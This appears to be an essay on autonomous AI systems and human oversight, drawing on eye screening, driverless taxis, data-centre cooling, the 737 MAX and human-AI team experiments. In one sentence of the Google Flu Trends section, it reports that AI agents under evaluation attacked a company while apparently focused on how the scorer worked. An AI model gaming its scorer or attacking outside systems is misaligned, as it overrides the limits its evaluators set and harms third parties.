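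These figures exclude some patients. Forty had no complete expert grading, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. It gave no result for another 33 because their photographs were poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system, the first in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation.

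An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff and partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. A team that had measured success only in the laboratory would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13%.

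Whether missing 13% of cases is tolerable depends on the alternative. If 1,000 people have the disease and half of them attend a perfect examination, the examination finds 500. A system with 87% sensitivity finds as many if it screens 575 of them, although the people it finds benefit only if they then see a specialist. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment but not unnecessary treatment, because the specialist examines the patient first. A missed case may mean a year's delay, which matters most when the disease is advanced, but the system detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

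The system checks for only one group of diseases, so a specialist could still find others. It did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA has authorised it only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

Evidence from use suggests that autonomous AI can improve access to screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023) reports that specialist clinics also became more productive, presumably because specialists spent less time on patients who did not need them. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026),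 the manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the results, which is unusual.

Higher attendance and productivity do not show that the system is as accurate in those clinics as it was in the trial. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. A specialist who examines a patient the system referred will find out if the referral was a false alarm. But nobody else looks at the photographs of a patient the system clears, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test. A clinic could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of cleared patients' photographs to an expert.

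Developers still run new trials when they change the equipment or build a rival system. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore funded a 2023 study at eight clinics of a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Much of this evidence also comes from companies with a product to sell, as the manufacturer of AEYE-DS employs some of the researchers.

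### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis meet the condition about speed, because neither a passenger nor remote staff could step in quickly enough in moving traffic. It is harder to measure how well they drive relative to people, because operators had to report even trivial contacts to the US government until the rules changed in 2025, while people report only about half of their crashes.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million miles (204 million km) that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared them with human drivers in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took crash and mileage data for 2023 and used detailed traffic counts to match the human benchmark to the places, days and hours in which Waymo's cars drove. Their results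 count every crash in which a Waymo car was involved, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The matching matters because Waymo's cars drive more in dense districts and late at night. People who drove that mix of miles would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 70% to 75%, so the adjustment accounts for only a small part of the result.

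An earlier peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes into 11 types over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now publishes figures by the same method for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are some of its counts of crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

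| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The "expected" column includes an estimate of injury crashes that people never reported to the police. Without that estimate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

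Waymo carried out all of this research, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) conducted one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower).

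Teoh and colleagues also help to explain the front-to-rear crashes. In those that involved two vehicles, other drivers hit the back of a Waymo car 13 times, and Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind twice. The sample included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was well below the human one or several times higher. The study had not completed peer review as of July 2026, and it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures.

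The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what drivers report to the police may explain the difference. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, which fits that explanation, but this figure is based on very few crashes.

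Streetsblog NYC also objects to using average human driving as the standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". The objection has some merit, because more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo calculates it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more drivers are drunk or tired, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. For a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, the average driver is still a reasonable comparison, since drunk and tired people drive there.

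About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, and the injury rates look better than the driving alone would make them. The airbag results depend less on the number of occupants and are just as favourable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for recent human-driven cars with modern safety features. Waymo also collaborated on that analysis.

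Fatal crashes have so far been too rare for a direct comparison. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate, as IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results support Waymo's system only within its operating domain, and another company's taxis might do much worse.

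They also count against part of what Shneiderman argued in 2020. He expected improvements such as collision avoidance to gradually reduce the need for a driver, with his regional centres taking over supervision. His diagram places the reliable, safe and trustworthy car in 2040, with both high automation and high human control. Waymo removed the driver first and still achieved a much lower crash rate than human drivers.

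That does not prove that a supervising driver would make a Waymo car less safe. A direct test would compare the same cars with and without a person at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues found 25 reportable crashes of Waymo cars under supervision, but Waymo does not publish its supervised mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate. Shneiderman's case for independent oversight is unaffected, and arguably stronger, because outsiders could check Waymo's claims only after regulators required companies to report crashes.

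### Cooling data centres

The fans, pumps and other equipment that cool the servers in Google's data centres use a great deal of electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind introduced an AI system that recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them. It cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

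Data centre operators learned from the advice of DeepMind's cooling system, for example that it was better to spread the load over more equipment. They also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that this feedback led DeepMind to let the system make the changes itself.

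Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted the effects of possible changes, and the system chose the best permitted one. In simplified form, it solved this problem:

choose a to minimise E(s, a), with T(s, a) inside the limits

Here s is the current state of the cooling system, a is a possible set of changes, E is the predicted energy use and T is the predicted temperature. The formula does not include the operators' time or understanding. One decision every five minutes is 288 a day, and an operator who merely copied each one into the controls would add only delay.

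At launch, the system used 12% less energy for each unit of cooling than the data centres had before AI control. Nine months later the saving was about 30%, an improvement that Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. The 40% figure for the earlier arrangement does not show that it was better, because the two figures come from different periods and perhaps different sites, and DeepMind had confined the automatic system to a narrower range of settings for safety. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

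Most of the engineering went into detecting and containing errors. The system discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the rest against the operators' list of safety constraints, and the data centre's local controls checked them again before carrying them out. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant switched to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, and conventional rules then ran the cooling. Temperatures in a large building usually change slowly enough for such measures to work, whereas a taxi in the middle of a junction has no neutral state to fall back on.

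The part of the installation that chose the settings was purely task-focused, because engineers scored it on energy alone. But operators could take over, so the installation as a whole was a form of supervisory control.

### Who sets the goals and limits

People do not disappear from any of these systems. They stop deciding individual cases and make their decisions in advance:

| System | Who sets the goal | Who sets the limits | What happens outside them |
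|---|---|---|---|
| Protein prediction | Biologists choose the protein, and CASP's assessors choose the score | Developers decide which kinds of molecule the program accepts | A laboratory determines the structure |
| Eye screening | The manufacturer sets accuracy targets after discussion with the FDA | The FDA decides which patients the system may test | A specialist examines the patient |
| Driverless taxi | The passenger chooses the destination | The company and regulators decide where and when the cars run | The car stops or remote staff help |
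| Data-centre cooling | Google decides to save energy | Operators list the safety constraints | Conventional rules or operators take over |

Some of these decisions are value judgements, and an accuracy score isn't enough to make them. The eye-screening system missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease and unnecessarily referred 65 of the others. Its makers could lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but the system would then make more unnecessary referrals. Someone has to decide how many wasted appointments are worth one earlier diagnosis. DeepMind made a similar choice when it gave up some energy savings for a wider margin of safety.

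For driverless taxis, the hardest such decision is how safe the cars must be. Waymo uses its own safety framework to decide whether to release new software, and uses crash data as a check afterwards. It says its crash comparisons are not meant to determine how safe is safe enough. Pedestrians and other drivers share the risk, but they can influence that decision only indirectly, through regulators, courts and public pressure.

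## What goes wrong when people are left out of the design

Engineers who set a system's goals and limits in advance may overlook someone who affects whether it works, such as a pilot, a nurse, a pedestrian or a member of the public whose habits supply the data. Engineers can fix some of these omissions by describing the task better. For others, they have to study the person and change the design, the training or the organisation.

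### Pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which Shneiderman treats as a case of excessive automation, is an unusually well-documented example of designers overlooking the operator. The system at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the usual sense. But designers could make the same mistakes when specifying any automatic system that shares control with a person.

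The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft already had a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated how Boeing had assessed the system's safety. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS worked as follows when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted:

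1. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
3. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. If that sensor kept reading high, MCAS could keep activating for the rest of the flight. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that several commands could tilt the stabiliser further than the crew could counter with the control column alone.

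On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 differed by as much as 59°, and the aircraft crashed, killing another 157 people.

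The NTSB found that Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly, but rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once and counter it with the ordinary controls, and that if it continued, they would follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which disconnects the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing had therefore included the pilots in its safety analysis, but treated them as a component with a known response. These findings suggest a different mistake from the one Shneiderman describes, which is that the designers believed MCAS could not fail.

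Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, the accident crews had to work out which warning to deal with first while diagnosing the problem.

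The crews also lacked information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. It cites an email about a 2013 meeting in which a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA supported a plan to avoid extra certification work and pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an older function. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

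Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to deal with an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response time of four seconds, according to the House committee's staff, or three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

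A task-focused engineer could reply that the specification was simply bad because it didn't require MCAS to be harmless after any single sensor failure, and that nobody needed to study pilots to improve it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* supports this, arguing that MCAS needed very little change to make a mistaken activation harmless. The revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the crew can still control the aircraft's pitch.

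What happened after the Lion Air crash also supports this reply. Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised runaway stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that disconnect the electric motor, and appear to have used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data show the motor working again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The FAA later required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Of the seven safety problems in its review, four concerned the behaviour of the flight-control software, two the alerts and the pilots' response, and one maintenance.

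However, engineers could not have limited the stabiliser's movement properly without knowing what pilots can do with the remaining controls. Disabling MCAS also does not stop a failed sensor from shaking the control column and producing conflicting readings. The FAA therefore also approved eight new or revised emergency procedures and further training. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly examine the effect of every alert that could accompany the failure.

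That part of the repair is unfinished. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the new model, approved in October 2026, has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, with changes that include a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737 says in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that pilots with a sensor problem currently have to work through an extensive checklist, which the new system will simplify.

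Pilots and mechanics made mistakes too. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor. On a flight the day before the crash, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to disconnect the motor. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention using the switches that disconnected it, so the next crew did not know the remedy. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* describes the Indonesian investigators' nine contributing factors, which included the accident crew's handling of the aircraft and their communication. One investigator said that the crash would not have happened without all nine. Comparing the two sensors would probably have made most of the human errors harmless, which also supports the task-focused engineer's case.

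### Nurses and patients: Google's eye test in Thailand

Workplace conditions can prevent a system from doing a task it does well in tests. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested Google's software on stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme. It detected about 97% of the cases needing referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders.

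In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied what happened when nurses used the software. They observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Nurses there had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

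The software rejected poor-quality photographs to protect its accuracy. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made good photographs harder to take. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a slightly blurred image that they thought they could read themselves. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected was sent to a specialist at another site.

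The software also needed an internet connection to upload each photograph. When the connection at one clinic failed for two hours, staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. At some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral might mean an unnecessary journey.

An accuracy score calculated only on readable photographs leaves out patients whose photographs the software cannot read, and whether they ever reach a specialist. As a rough illustration, suppose that the software detects 97% of the disease in readable photographs but cannot read the photographs of 21% of the patients who have it. It then detects about 77% of all patients with the disease. If half of those with unreadable photographs travel to a specialist who makes no mistakes, the total rises to about 87%, so the result depends partly on the cost of getting to the hospital.

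In the American trial of LumineticsCore, poor photographs left only about 4% of patients without a result. The Thai figure counts images instead of patients, so the two are not directly comparable. But the makers of LumineticsCore had designed its procedure for newly trained camera operators.

Google changed the procedure after the Thai observations, so they should not be read as a description of its system today. Under the new procedure, an eye specialist reviewed unreadable photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) later reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. The software detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who read the same photographs, and its specificity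 was about the same.

Engineers could have addressed much of what Beede and colleagues found with a better task specification, for example by training the model on darker photographs and running it on a computer in the clinic. But somebody had to visit the clinics to learn that these requirements mattered. A more accurate model also would not have shortened the journey to the hospital. The specialist's review reduced unnecessary journeys by changing what people did.

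### Pedestrians, firefighters and remote staff: driverless taxis

Waymo's crash rates are well below those of human drivers, but a crash rate does not measure how a car behaves after hitting someone or at a fire. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

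Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published Exponent's analysis in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which its rules required the car to leave the traffic lane. One of the cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not correctly classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

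The rule failed because the design had not allowed for a person under the car, although pulling over is a sensible way to protect traffic after a minor collision. A task-focused engineer would add a requirement that the car stay where it is if it has lost track of someone nearby. Cruise did something similar in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

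That might be enough for the same kind of crash. But lack of time, the usual reason for leaving people out, no longer applied once the car had stopped. A remote assistant could have looked at the camera images before the car moved again, and might also have recognised other situations that the engineers had not listed.

No specification of the driving task would have prevented Cruise's failures in dealing with regulators after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the collision, or tried to despite a poor internet connection, but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following month.

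Firefighters also have to deal with driverless cars. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of these cars interfering with its work, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. A human driver who is in the way can respond to a shout or a wave. For an empty car, engineers have to provide another way to communicate, such as a telephone line that staff answer quickly, and fire crews have to know how to use it.

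School buses are closer to an ordinary driving task, because the law defines when a car must stop for one. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses at least 19 times that school year. Some of these cases occurred after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and it filed a recall that month. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. A better task specification should be enough to solve this problem, but until the software meets it, children's safety depends on an agreement between the district and Waymo.

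During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars added to the congestion, and the company suspended the service. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late and left cars waiting.

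Suppose 70 assistants serve 1,000 cars and each request takes half a minute, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, there are about 17 requests a minute and few cars wait. In a power cut, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can then keep only 140 × 5 = 700 cars moving. The other 300 stand still at any given time, waiting for an assistant or getting an answer. A company that planned its staffing around the average number of requests would miss this problem, because a power cut affects all the cars at once.

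Until recently, companies disclosed little about remote assistance. In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, and that some of them worked in the Philippines. A ratio of about 43 cars per assistant suggests that most cars need no help most of the time. The ratio does not show how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, or what happens when an assistant gives bad advice. A city would need this information to judge how the service might cope with an earthquake.

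A task-focused engineer could say that the company only has to correct each problem once to improve the whole fleet. This is an advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn separately. It helps most when the car can recognise the problem from its own sensors, as with the lights on a school bus, and much less when firefighters need to move an empty car immediately.

### Murphy's law of autonomous robots

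Robin Murphy, a roboticist known for her work on rescue robots, anticipated this dependence on people. Her "law" of autonomous robots is that any robot system put into use will be less autonomous than its designers intended, which will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem. Shneiderman quotes it from a 2004 paper by David Woods and colleagues.

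The second prediction follows from how teams plan projects. A team that expects a robot to work alone has little reason to pay for a control room, train staff or design displays for them. When the robot falls short, people have to do the remaining work with poor equipment, and that work often consists of the cases the engineers understood least.

In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues reviewed trials of autonomous vessels, mostly in Norway. At the start of 2021, the developers of a small passenger ferry said an operator would be able to intervene from a remote control centre, but none of the projects reviewed had built such a centre or planned in detail how to run one. During testing, a small-scale version of the ferry had already lost control and run into the harbour after its positioning system failed.

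Poor coordination can lead to accidents with remotely piloted aircraft. Hoem and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found large American drones had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about one for crewed aircraft. They name inattention to human factors, such as poorly designed controls in ground stations, as a leading cause. The drones' equipment was also less mature, so better controls would not have removed the whole difference.

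Murphy's law is a rule of thumb that is hard to disprove, because a company can always set a more ambitious target and fall short again. Airbags and anti-lock brakes seem to be exceptions, since their designers aimed for autonomy in one small, predictable task and achieved it. The law is most useful for ambitious projects in changing conditions.

For a ferry still in trials, spending on the control room should come first, because developers need the operators most while the robot is least reliable. The task-focused reply is that the shortfall is temporary and the money would be better spent on the robot. But even later, a small shortfall can matter a great deal if many robots need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut.

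### The public: Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated how common flu was from what people searched for. It depended on the behaviour of millions of people, though it had no operator for its designers to overlook. Official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived a week or two late, and Google hoped to give health officials an earlier warning. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with past CDC data and kept the 45 that fitted best.

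The searches were a proxy measure for illness. In simplified form:

flu searches = ill people × searches per ill person + searches by healthy people

The model could estimate the number of ill people only if the other quantities behaved as they had in the past. Suppose that 1,000 ill people once made two searches each and healthy people made none. If the search engine later prompts each ill person to make a third search, the total rises from 2,000 to 3,000. The model's estimate then rises from 1,000 ill people to 1,500, although nobody else has caught flu.

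In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined the failure. Starting in August 2011, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, Google estimated more than twice the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. News coverage may have led healthy people to search, but Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes that Google had made to its search engine. It had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Some Google engineers were therefore changing the search habits that others were using to estimate flu levels.

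Shneiderman blames programmers who did not anticipate such changes and were unreasonably confident that they could build foolproof autonomous systems. Lazer and colleagues offered a practical remedy, which was to combine Google's estimates with CDC data. They found that three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

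A better task specification would probably have been enough in this case. It could have required the team to recalibrate the model whenever new CDC figures arrived and to show that the model improved on those figures. The engineers would not have needed to interview people with flu, but a warning before colleagues changed the search page would still have helped them.

A proxy can also fail because the system being scored focuses on the measure itself. This may have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to an August 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

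## When people and AI together do better than either alone

Designs that leave people out can fail, as the Boeing and Cruise cases show, but including people does not guarantee a better result. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people and AI do better together, and their findings depend heavily on what they compare the combination with.

### Two tests of joint performance

An AI system passes the augmentation test if a person does better with it than without it, and the complementarity test if the two together do better than either alone.

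A person with an AI's help can do better than the person alone, which is augmentation, without also doing better than the AI alone, which complementarity requires. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but using the AI alone would have been better if accuracy were the only goal.

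A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and that the person keeps any answer on which the two agree. Out of 100 reviews:

| | Reviews | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 40 | Right |
| Only the AI is right | 33 | Depends on whose answer the person chooses |
| Only the person is right | 15 | Depends on whose answer the person chooses |
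| Both are wrong | 12 | Wrong |

To reach 69, the person must choose correctly on 29 of the 48 disagreements, or 60%, which is better than chance. But always following the AI would have given the right answer on 33 of them, or 69%, so the person's judgement lowered the total.

The same researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time, so this pair passed both tests. On the same assumptions, people would have chosen correctly on about 31 of 36 disagreements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The two experiments fit that explanation but do not prove it, since the AI's mistakes may be easier to see in a bird picture than in a hotel review.

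The complementarity test matters most to an organisation that is free to use the AI alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the augmentation test may be enough. Some tasks also have no AI-only version. In a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the live video, but a doctor has to steer the instrument. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial of such software with 685 patients. The software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

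### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126, and kept those that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements or used several measures of success, so the analysis included 370 comparisons.

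To combine accuracy rates, error counts and quality scores, Vaccaro and colleagues put every comparison on a common scale called Hedges' g. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the formula is:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

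Against people alone, the average was +0.64, so pairs usually passed the augmentation test. This figure may be too high, because the analysis found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to reach publication. Against whichever of the two was better alone, the average was negative:

| Experiments | Pair against the better of person and AI (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
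| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed list of answers. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Human-AI pairs did significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to show that the pairs beat the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often combines an idea from the person with routine filling-in that a machine can do.

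Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone made a larger difference. This is awkward for advocates of human-AI collaboration, because a better model can move a task from the last row of the table to the row above it. The person then gains more from the advice, but the pair does worse than the AI alone.

Results varied enormously between experiments, and the averages mostly describe one arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so it is unclear whether this arrangement helps or hurts.

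Most of these AI systems were also older classifiers and prediction models that did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done a similar analysis of only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that tested the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore cannot show whether pairs do better than the AI alone.

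AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the later analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out work that had not passed peer review, so it lags behind the latest models. Individual figures may contain errors, but the overall pattern is the same as in 2024 and comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

### The MASAI trial

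Most of these experiments added advice to a job that otherwise stayed the same. The Swedish MASAI trial changed the job. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated to put roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
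3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once unaided, then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, at which two of them decided together.

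The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

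| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
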